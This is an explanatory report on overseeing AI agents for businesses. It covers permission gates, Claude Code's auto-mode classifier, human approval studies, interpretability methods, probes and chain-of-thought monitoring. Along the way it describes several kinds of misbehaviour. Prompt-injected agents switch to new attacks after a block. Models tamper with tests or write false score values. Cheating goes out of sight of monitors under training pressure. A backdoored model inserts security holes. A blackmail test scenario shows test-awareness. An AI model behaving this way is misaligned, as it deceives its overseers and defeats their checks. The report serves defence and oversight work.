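Most of these tests use a fixed list of actions. In deployment, blocking an action changes the text the agent reads next, and therefore what it proposes to do.

Ray measured the combined effect by running an agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two judges. The agent and both judges were small Qwen2.5 models. The 3B judge has about three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the 7B judge has about seven billion.

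| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The 3B gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the 560 office tasks, it blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%, with no security benefit, because no attack succeeded there even without a gate. The lighter gate did little harm, but its small reduction in attacks could have been due to chance.

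A good score on the fixed list didn't predict success in live runs. Gemma 2 9B was Ray's reference judge on the list. At its strictest setting on the banking tasks, it blocked 35% of calls. This reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

Some attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. Ray reran 389 tasks and compared each one with and without a gate. With the 3B judge, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 new ones appeared. With the 7B judge, it prevented 29, but 22 new ones appeared, a net reduction of only 7. Ray attributes the new attacks to the agent switching to a different attack after the gate blocked an action. Some of the difference may be noise, since repeated runs varied slightly even without a gate.

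This is why recordings of an agent working without a gate can't fully predict how it will behave with one. Ray proves this with two hypothetical agents that propose the same first actions and are checked by judges with the same error rates. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Their recordings without a gate are identical, but the gate has to block the second agent far more often.

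The cost rule needs an extra term to allow for this. In Ray's version, the gate should block when

*pL* − *C*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

where Γ is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after allowing the action. If nothing later depends on the decision, Γ is zero and the earlier rule returns. If blocked agents tend to come back with something worse, Γ is positive and the gate needs stronger evidence before it blocks.

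A gate can also do better by keeping a record of what it has blocked. In Ray's model, the agent gets one retry, which always receives the same low score. The retry has a 60% chance of being a violation if the blocked action scored high, but only 2% if it scored low. A gate that uses only the current score can't distinguish these cases. To keep the risk of a violation at 5%, the best gate without memory blocks an average of 0.86 permitted actions per task, compared with 0.55 for the best gate with memory. The numbers are invented, but a real gate could easily store its earlier verdicts.

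*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured how task success changes when a guard gives the agent a reason for each block. The guard enforced formally written rules in simulated customer service. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when it explained its refusals, and 68.9% when it denied calls without explanation. Only the drop under unexplained denials was statistically significant. The effect also varied with the agent's model, from a gain of 4.4 points for one small Qwen model to a loss of 6.5 points for a larger one, so a company would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models.

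## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch its mistakes?

People who approve an agent's actions often miss its mistakes. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 people working with its coding agent each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only about one in seven refused. An automatic approver blocked most of the same commands, but a similar approver did far worse on ambiguous requests in another test. People catch more mistakes when the approval request shows an action's consequences, though they still approve many harmful actions.

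### Why frequent prompts lose their worth

An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse an action before the harness carries it out. Anthropic has published figures on both human and automatic approval for Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, use the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A session can involve dozens of prompts, mostly for harmless steps, and people stop reading them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

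In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were fine, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The steps users take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of a problem. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Too many prompts can therefore lead users to turn them off, leaving a company with no human review.

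*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites a survey of five commercial agents. The survey found that users often have to choose between burdensome approvals and opaque decisions by a model, such as those made in Claude Code's auto mode.

### How the automatic approver works

Auto mode relies on the classifier mentioned earlier, which checks the agent's actions in the user's place. The mode began as an option, and Anthropic made it the default on individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that later versions start in auto mode on every plan. A proposed action goes through these steps:

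1. The harness applies any fixed rules that the company or user has set. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule always prompts a person. A narrow "allow" rule, such as permission to run one test command, lets the action through, but the harness suspends rules broad enough to allow any program.
2. Actions that only read or search skip the classifier. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them using the project's saved history.
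3. Other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is itself a language model. Its first stage answers with a single token, to block or to allow, and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage receives the same text and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.
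5. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent can try another way until it reaches the limit of three denials in a row or twenty in total. The harness then calls in the user, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's other text, because the agent could use it to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. The harness also removes tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

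Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Auto mode uses the user's messages as evidence of consent. According to Anthropic's settings guide, a user who writes "force-push this branch" has authorised a force-push, a command that overwrites a project's shared history, but a user who writes "clean up the repo" has not. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the instruction was in the user's own message. Auto mode can therefore restrain an agent that goes beyond its user's request, but it may do little to stop an employee who requests something harmful.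 To block an action whatever the employee says, a company needs a fixed "deny" rule.

### The March 2026 figures

In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

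The second stage greatly reduces false blocks but lets more violations through. On its own, the first stage would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions.

Because the 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

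In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as approval. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for people who reviewed every action carefully.

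### People against the classifier

Perhaps few people review actions that carefully. For the August comparison, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under test. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

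The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue can explain the testers' decline, but not why they approved about five in six commands even early on.

Having a person check what the classifier allowed would have helped very little in this test. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 the classifier stopped alone. A person might help more when the danger depends on something only they know, such as who owns a server.

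Anthropic was testing its own product, and the study's design leaves some doubts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic reports no false-block rate for either side and doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, the decline would overstate the effect of fatigue. Willison also pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

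Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Anthropic did not randomly assign users to a mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work people do in each.

Two outside companies tested auto mode with attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when permission checks were bypassed, so this result is weak evidence about how much the classifier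 helps.

Even after making auto mode the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why an independent test found 81% misses

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it has too little information about the user's systems. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches of a software project, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. For each request, they listed which items the user had authorised the agent to change. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers the user's job for that ticket but not a colleague's job with almost the same name.

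The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposed 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unauthorised actions (81%).

The result differs from Anthropic's 17% partly because the classifier never received some of the actions. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, and 51 of those were unauthorised. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and of stored files in the project folder, so an agent that couldn't find the usual command could delete an item by editing the list. In many companies, editing a local file would not delete anything from cloud storage, although some run live systems from files like these. Excluding these edits, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70%.

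The choice of tasks matters too. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put forbidden items next to permitted ones. To distinguish two similar jobs, the classifier would need information about who owns each one, which is usually in the tool results it never receives.

The two tests also differ in how violations were labelled. Anthropic's set contains only cases that someone had noticed, whereas Ji and colleagues counted any action that affected an item outside the authorised list. They had Claude Opus label actions by this standard, and a human checker agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing the six disputed labels would change the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points, so labelling errors don't explain the gap.

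The classifier also wrongly blocked 32% of the authorised actions it checked, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's sample of everyday work. Overall, auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

Ji and colleagues do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's. They tested the April version on deliberately difficult tasks, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project has unsaved work that a command could discard. Still, a company whose agent must choose among near-identical accounts, servers or customer records should not rely on a rate measured on everyday coding.

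### Fatigue or too much trust?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when contrary evidence is available. Unlike fatigue, it can affect how a person responds to the first approval prompt. If it accounts for a large share of missed mistakes, showing people fewer prompts will not be enough.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions, and the group decided on the other ten. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading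 private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40.3% of the out-of-task ones. Those who received only ten prompts approved 46.1%, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions it was asked about. The 66.8% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures, because the group received no prompts for actions its rules already allowed or forbade. But even counting its rules and decisions together, the share of out-of-task actions it stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

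These approvals were not all mistakes. The out-of-task action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. No real money or data was at stake. Neither Yan's experiment nor the August study compared an agent's request with the same request from a person, so they can't separate automation bias from haste or indifference.

### Approving plans and saving prompts for what matters

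Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that people give plans more thought. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic did not test whether reviewers catch dangerous steps in plans.

A plan also can't account for a planted instruction that the agent reads halfway through the task, so a gate still has to check each later action against the plan.

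*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, recommends confirming the goal and scope first, then matching permissions to risk. Low-risk actions should proceed automatically, risky ones should need approval, and some should be impossible for the agent to take. The invoice assistant, for example, could read invoices freely, but it would have to ask before the first payment to any new account and would be unable to change its own payment cap. The study also recommends ways to undo mistakes. People then don't have to catch every problem in advance, and approval prompts matter most for actions that nobody can reverse.

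In Claude Code, a company can force such prompts with "ask" rules, but Anthropic warns that these match only the start of a command. A rule for "git push", which uploads code to a shared project, does not apply if the agent puts an option between the two words. Anthropic recommends checking the full command where that matters.

### Showing the consequence

A person can't catch a problem that the approval prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so to expose the problem, the prompt would have to show the file's contents and the user's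 original instruction.

The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
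| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The adjusted rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence statement than with the full log, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt. In a business, far fewer than half of the requests would be unsafe, and reviewers would probably be less alert.

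The better prompts take longer to read. At the median times, 100 short prompts would take about 27 minutes and 100 consequence statements about 55 minutes, so the better prompts are more practical if a company asks for approval less often.

The consequence statement must also come from a source the agent can't influence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into which file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, but the reviewer gets no warning about any violation it misses.

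Software can find out what a shell command would do by running it in a sealed copy of the project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a settings file. Their system, Caper, runs each command with the network switched off and gives a model judge a summary of what changed. If the judge rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state.

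On 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 62.7% to 6.9%. The agent and the approver in these runs used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the figures are not the error rates of Anthropic's product. In another comparison, a judge that only predicted a command's effects wrongly blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks, compared with 1.0% when it was given the observed effects.

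Wu and colleagues did not test whether such summaries help human reviewers. A company also cannot rehearse a bank transfer in a sandbox, because the money would really be sent. But the invoice assistant's prompt could at least include a warning that the firm has never paid this account and that the printer's earlier invoices gave a different account.

### Checking afterwards

A company can also review a sample of the agent's completed actions. This comes too late to stop those actions, but the reviewer can see the whole action record and doesn't hold up anyone's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. It also found that developers who watch an agent's output, interrupting it when necessary, review its approval requests less closely.

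Random samples have to be large to reveal rare failures. If one action in 200 is a violation, a reviewer needs to examine about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It therefore makes sense to sample payments and deletions more heavily than calendar entries.

A company could use the August study's method to measure how often its own approvers miss dangerous requests. It would occasionally show them dangerous requests that the harness will never carry out, involving the kinds of action they normally handle, and count how many they approve.

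## How much of an agent's reasoning can a business see?

A business can have a complete record of its agent's actions and still lack most of the reasoning behind them. The supplier may send only part of the text the model wrote, and nobody can fully explain the computation that produced that text.

These gaps have different causes, so they need different remedies. A company can't buy a full explanation of the computation because researchers do not yet understand it. The missing reasoning text is on the supplier's servers, and the supplier could hand it over. The volume of text is also a problem. If a firm's agents complete 200 tasks a day, each with 40 steps and half a page of text per step, they produce 4,000 pages a day. The firm owns all of those pages, but it will need software to read most of them.

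### What makers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them on safety, evaluation and social impact. Those eight items make 240 entries across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them (56%). The missing share was 66% for enterprise agents, which companies buy to automate office work, and 44% for chat agents.

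The researchers found no results from the maker's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about tests by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had their own safety report, rather than one on the underlying model. A report on the model alone leaves out the agent's tools, memory and rules, which also affect its behaviour.

Makers also differ in how much of a run they show. Ten agents showed users a detailed log of actions and the chain of thought. Six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed log of tool calls. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

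An empty entry means the researchers found no public information, though the maker may still have run tests. The researchers gave the makers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. A large customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement.

Sometimes the seller doesn't have the information either. Nearly all the agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and most of the agents' makers did not build those models. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI models, which the software selects automatically. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with the agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. A buyer should ask for test results on the agent itself and for notice before the underlying model changes.

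### What researchers can find inside a model

Anyone who has a model's files can record everything that happens inside it. As the model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations. These numbers are hard to interpret. A single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers can't simply label the units one by one.

They look instead for features, which are patterns across many units that correspond to one concept each. A common method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations *h* as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

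*h* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + *a*₃*f*₃ + …

Each *f* is a feature, and each *a* is its strength. Training forces most strengths to be zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Researchers can then look at the texts that activate a feature and name it, for example, "bank details". They can also trace how some features affect others on the way to an output, in a chain called a circuit.

A feature that appears whenever the model reads bank details may still have no effect on what the model does with them. Researchers therefore also need to test causation by removing or replacing the feature and checking whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features that sparse autoencoders find may play no causal role or may not really exist in the model.

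Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to explain networks trained on group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative, and a third showed in 2025 that both explanations had gaps.

### Reading words the model does not write

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a method for reading some of what a model computes but does not write down. The method is called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it identifies a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later.

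1. At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Let *h*(ℓ, *t*) be the list at layer ℓ and position *t*. After the last layer, a fixed matrix *W* turns the list into a score for every possible next token.
2. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the list at a middle layer would change the final list, at the same position and at later ones. The result is a matrix of rates of change, which mathematicians call a Jacobian.
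3. They average this matrix over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

   *J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

Averaging keeps what a pattern generally makes the model more likely to say and removes effects specific to one prompt.
4. To read the model as it runs, they multiply its current list by *J*(ℓ), rescale the result and apply *W*. The readout is the highest-scoring tokens.

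Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes the causal tests. In one, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in the readout, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The model was therefore using the pattern to reach its answer, which the readout alone could not have shown.

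The same kind of swap can affect several tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. The researchers conclude that many parts of the network use one shared set of patterns.

The lens also produced readouts that would interest a business. When Claude read search results containing a planted instruction, the readout included "injection" and "fake". In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, the readout included "manipulation".

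These are individual cases, though, and a company needs error rates before it uses such readouts to block actions. An assistant handling a customer's complaint about fraud might also produce the word "manipulation" while doing nothing wrong, so the company would have to measure how often the suspicious words appear in harmless runs.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests that an agent's good behaviour in a company's tests may partly depend on the model recognising them as tests. In an artificial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an e-mail assistant and came across material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never blackmailed the executive, but the readout contained "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns associated with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail, though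 suppressing them may also have disturbed other processing.

### Why this does not yet explain a long agent run

Most methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one particular token. An agent's run can contain many thousands of tokens, interrupted by replies from tools, and the agent may have reached the important decision gradually. Barez and colleagues write that it is still hard to summarise the computation behind such long behaviour. If the assistant pays the wrong supplier at step 30 because it misread a name at step 4, an explanation of the token that completed the account number will probably not trace the error back to the misread name.

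The Jacobian lens also has limits. It finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can show "fraud" more readily than "a supplier we have never paid before", although the paper describes extensions for longer phrases. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers, and the patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model. When the researchers deleted the most active of these patterns, Claude lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. A payment that the model makes by routine might therefore leave little trace in the readout.

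The amount of computation is another obstacle. Training the networks that some circuit methods use can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with nine billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Automation may help. Researchers have given language models interpretability tools to investigate other models, but according to Barez and colleagues, the tools have not yet clearly improved on investigations that only test behaviour.

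A company can also read too much into the results of partial methods. Suppose a supplier reports that it "found no deception circuit" after examining 30% of a model's computation. One could still be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues, who give this example, recommend that such reports state how much of the computation was examined. They regard the obstacles as open problems, not as proof that long runs can never be explained.

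### Probes as run-time checks

A guardrail can use a model's internals without a full explanation of them. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations to detect a single property, such as whether the text contains a planted instruction. In its simplest form, it computes a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h* values are activations. The developer records activations on labelled examples, then chooses the weights *w* and constant *b* that best separate the two groups. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe's only extra computation is this sum, whereas a model judge has to process the whole text again.

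Barez and colleagues describe a case where probes worked very well. In 2024, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Other researchers then built probes that detected from the model's activations whether the behaviour had been triggered. The probes had an AUC above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect score.

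The test favoured the probes because researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. A company doesn't know which hidden faults its agent's model has. A probe also shows only that the activations contain some information, and a causal test is needed to establish that the model uses it.

A cheap probe could still reduce the cost of a good judge if the company ran the probe on every proposed action and called the judge only for those it flagged. Suppose, hypothetically, that the probe flags 500 of 10,000 actions. At the price quoted earlier for GPT-6 Astra as a judge, checking those 500 would cost about $6, compared with about $122 for all 10,000. Harmless actions would also get through more often, as with the two stages of auto mode.

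The disadvantage is that the judge never sees violations the probe misses. If the probe catches 95% of violations and the judge catches 90% of those it receives, together they catch 85.5%. So the company should set the probe to flag readily and rely on the judge to reject most of the false alarms.

Probes can also fail without anyone noticing. A probe trained on planted instructions in English may miss one in German without reporting an error. Barez and colleagues advise developers to keep measuring how well such tools work on live data and to combine them with checks on behaviour, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

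### Who can look inside

What a company can inspect depends mainly on how it obtains the model. A company that uses a model only through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another) receives text but no activations, so it cannot train a probe or run a causal test on the model's internals.

| How the company obtains the model | Written reasoning | Internal computation |
|---|---|---|
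| Inside a ready-made agent product | All, a summary or nothing, depending on the maker | No access |
| Through an API, with the company's own harness | All, a summary or nothing, depending on the supplier | No access, unless the supplier runs checks and passes on the results |
| As an open-weight model on machines the company controls | All of it | Full access to activations for probes, lenses and causal tests |

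Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens and an online demonstration on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can use the method. A business that downloads a model gets its raw activations, but no more explanation of its computation than it would get with a rented model, so it still needs people who can interpret the activations.

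### Reading the written reasoning

The chain of thought is much easier to use because it is in ordinary language. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the agent's written reasoning, usually together with its actions, and flags signs of misbehaviour. The monitor also helps when the reasoning is long, since it can read thousands of pages and pass a few to a person.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gave early evidence that access to a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch misbehavior. OpenAI was training a model on programming tasks in which it had to pass a set of automatic tests. The model sometimes cheated by tampering with the tests instead of writing a working program. The monitor, GPT-4o, caught far more of the cheating when it received the reasoning as well as the actions, because the model often stated its plan openly, in phrases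 such as "Let's hack". A deliberate fault in 10,000 lines of new code could be very hard to find without such a remark.

### Why written reasoning can leave out the cause

A model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, and the computation behind each token can include steps that never appear in the text. The spider example shows this on a small scale. In another of Anthropic's tests, researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The readout showed "nine" and later "seven", but Claude wrote only the sentence. If a model does a step without writing it down, a monitor that reads only the text will miss it.

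Training can make the omissions worse. OpenAI penalised its model during training whenever the monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less, but almost none of the remaining cheating was visible in its reasoning. In one example, the model discussed possible causes of a bug at length in its reasoning, then changed the test so that it would pass whatever the program did.

In this experiment, OpenAI deliberately gave the monitor only the agent's reasoning, not its actions. A monitor that had also received the changed test might have caught that case. So the experiment shows that the reasoning can stop being a useful sign of this kind of cheating, not that the cheating is undetectable. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought.

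This advice gives suppliers a reason to withhold the full text from customers, because reasoning that nobody has trained to be presentable may break the supplier's own content rules. OpenAI suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean the text before users see it. The supplier could then still monitor the original, but the customer could monitor only the edited version, which may leave out the sentence that reveals a problem.

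### How much a monitor can learn from it

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the company's attempt to measure this. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict some property of the agent's behaviour, and it depends on both the monitor and the agent. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, using three approaches:

- **Changing the input.** The researchers add something to the task, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor can find evidence that it changed the agent's behaviour.
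- **Checking the method.** They choose problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify the one the agent used.
- **Checking the outcome.** They use tasks where they can reliably establish whether the agent cheated, and check whether the monitor can predict this.

The evaluations use a score called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it does not flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest runs scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

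In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that read only actions and answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. Models did not become noticeably harder to monitor over two large training runs, though OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs could have a different effect.

Monitorability was weakest for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users to please them, and was very low on one test of it, called Scruples. A customer-service agent might therefore grant a refund because the customer was insistent, but mention only the refund policy in its reasoning. To catch this, a business would do better to check the refund against the order record than to rely on the agent's reasoning.

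OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be nearly as capable as a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But it uses more computation, so a business may have to choose between lower cost and easier monitoring. The smaller model may also take longer to answer, which matters less for reconciling invoices overnight than for a live conversation with a customer.

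The evaluations cover OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 Thinking and three outside models whose makers gave access to the full reasoning. Newer models may be easier or harder to monitor, so a company can't assume that a result still holds when its supplier replaces the model. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may recognise the tests, and that the results may not apply to misbehaviour in ordinary use.

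### A monitor at work

OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring on the coding agents its own employees run. In March 2026, it reported that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking covered 99.9% of these agents' traffic. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and people review the more serious alerts within 30 minutes. Some of the agents it flagged had tried to get around restrictions to finish a task their user had set.

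The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local set-ups that the monitor did not cover. Other controls may also be weakest in those set-ups, so the small percentage doesn't mean the gap carries little risk.

The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, and more. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the monitor's miss rate, because nobody knows how much the monitor and the employees both missed. A monitor from the same model family as the agent may also share its blind spots. OpenAI also has older models check the same runs, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

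A business could copy the design, provided its supplier sends the reasoning text. Reviewing an alert within half an hour is too slow to stop a payment, but fast enough to keep a faulty agent from repeating the error all day.

### Asking the agent why it acted

When a business asks an agent to explain a mistake, a plausible answer doesn't establish the cause, because the model writes it after the event from the conversation so far. This is true of the explanation Crane received after the PocketOS deletion.

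An Anthropic experiment shows that a model's answer about a task can differ from what drives its work on the task. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked to. Its answer depended on the pattern they had changed, while its writing did not. Because the researchers created this mismatch artificially, the experiment doesn't show how often such mismatches occur in ordinary use.

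OpenAI found something similar when it asked models follow-up questions after a task, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The monitor got more information when it could read the reasoning a model wrote before replying than when it received only the reply. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, but they suggest that a business that sees only its agent's answers to such questions misses the more informative part.

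A firm can get better evidence about what caused an agent's action by changing the input and running the task again, which works even through an API. Barez and colleagues list such tests as one way to check whether a model's stated reasons match its computation. Suppose the assistant paid the printer twice, and the bank's first reply in the log was "request timed out". The firm can replay the run with a simulated bank, 50 times with that reply and 50 times with a clear confirmation. If the assistant pays twice in 30 of the timeout runs and only one of the confirmation runs, the timeout makes a double payment far more likely, regardless of the assistant's stated reasons.

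The firm can run this test only if it has the exact inputs from the original run and access to the same version of the model, and it can test only the causes it thinks of. Because the model's output varies between runs, the result shows what tends to cause double payments, not what happened inside the model in the original run. That may be enough for the firm, because it identifies something to fix. After a timeout, the harness should check with the bank whether the first payment went through before it allows another.

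## Can control of behaviour stand in for understanding?

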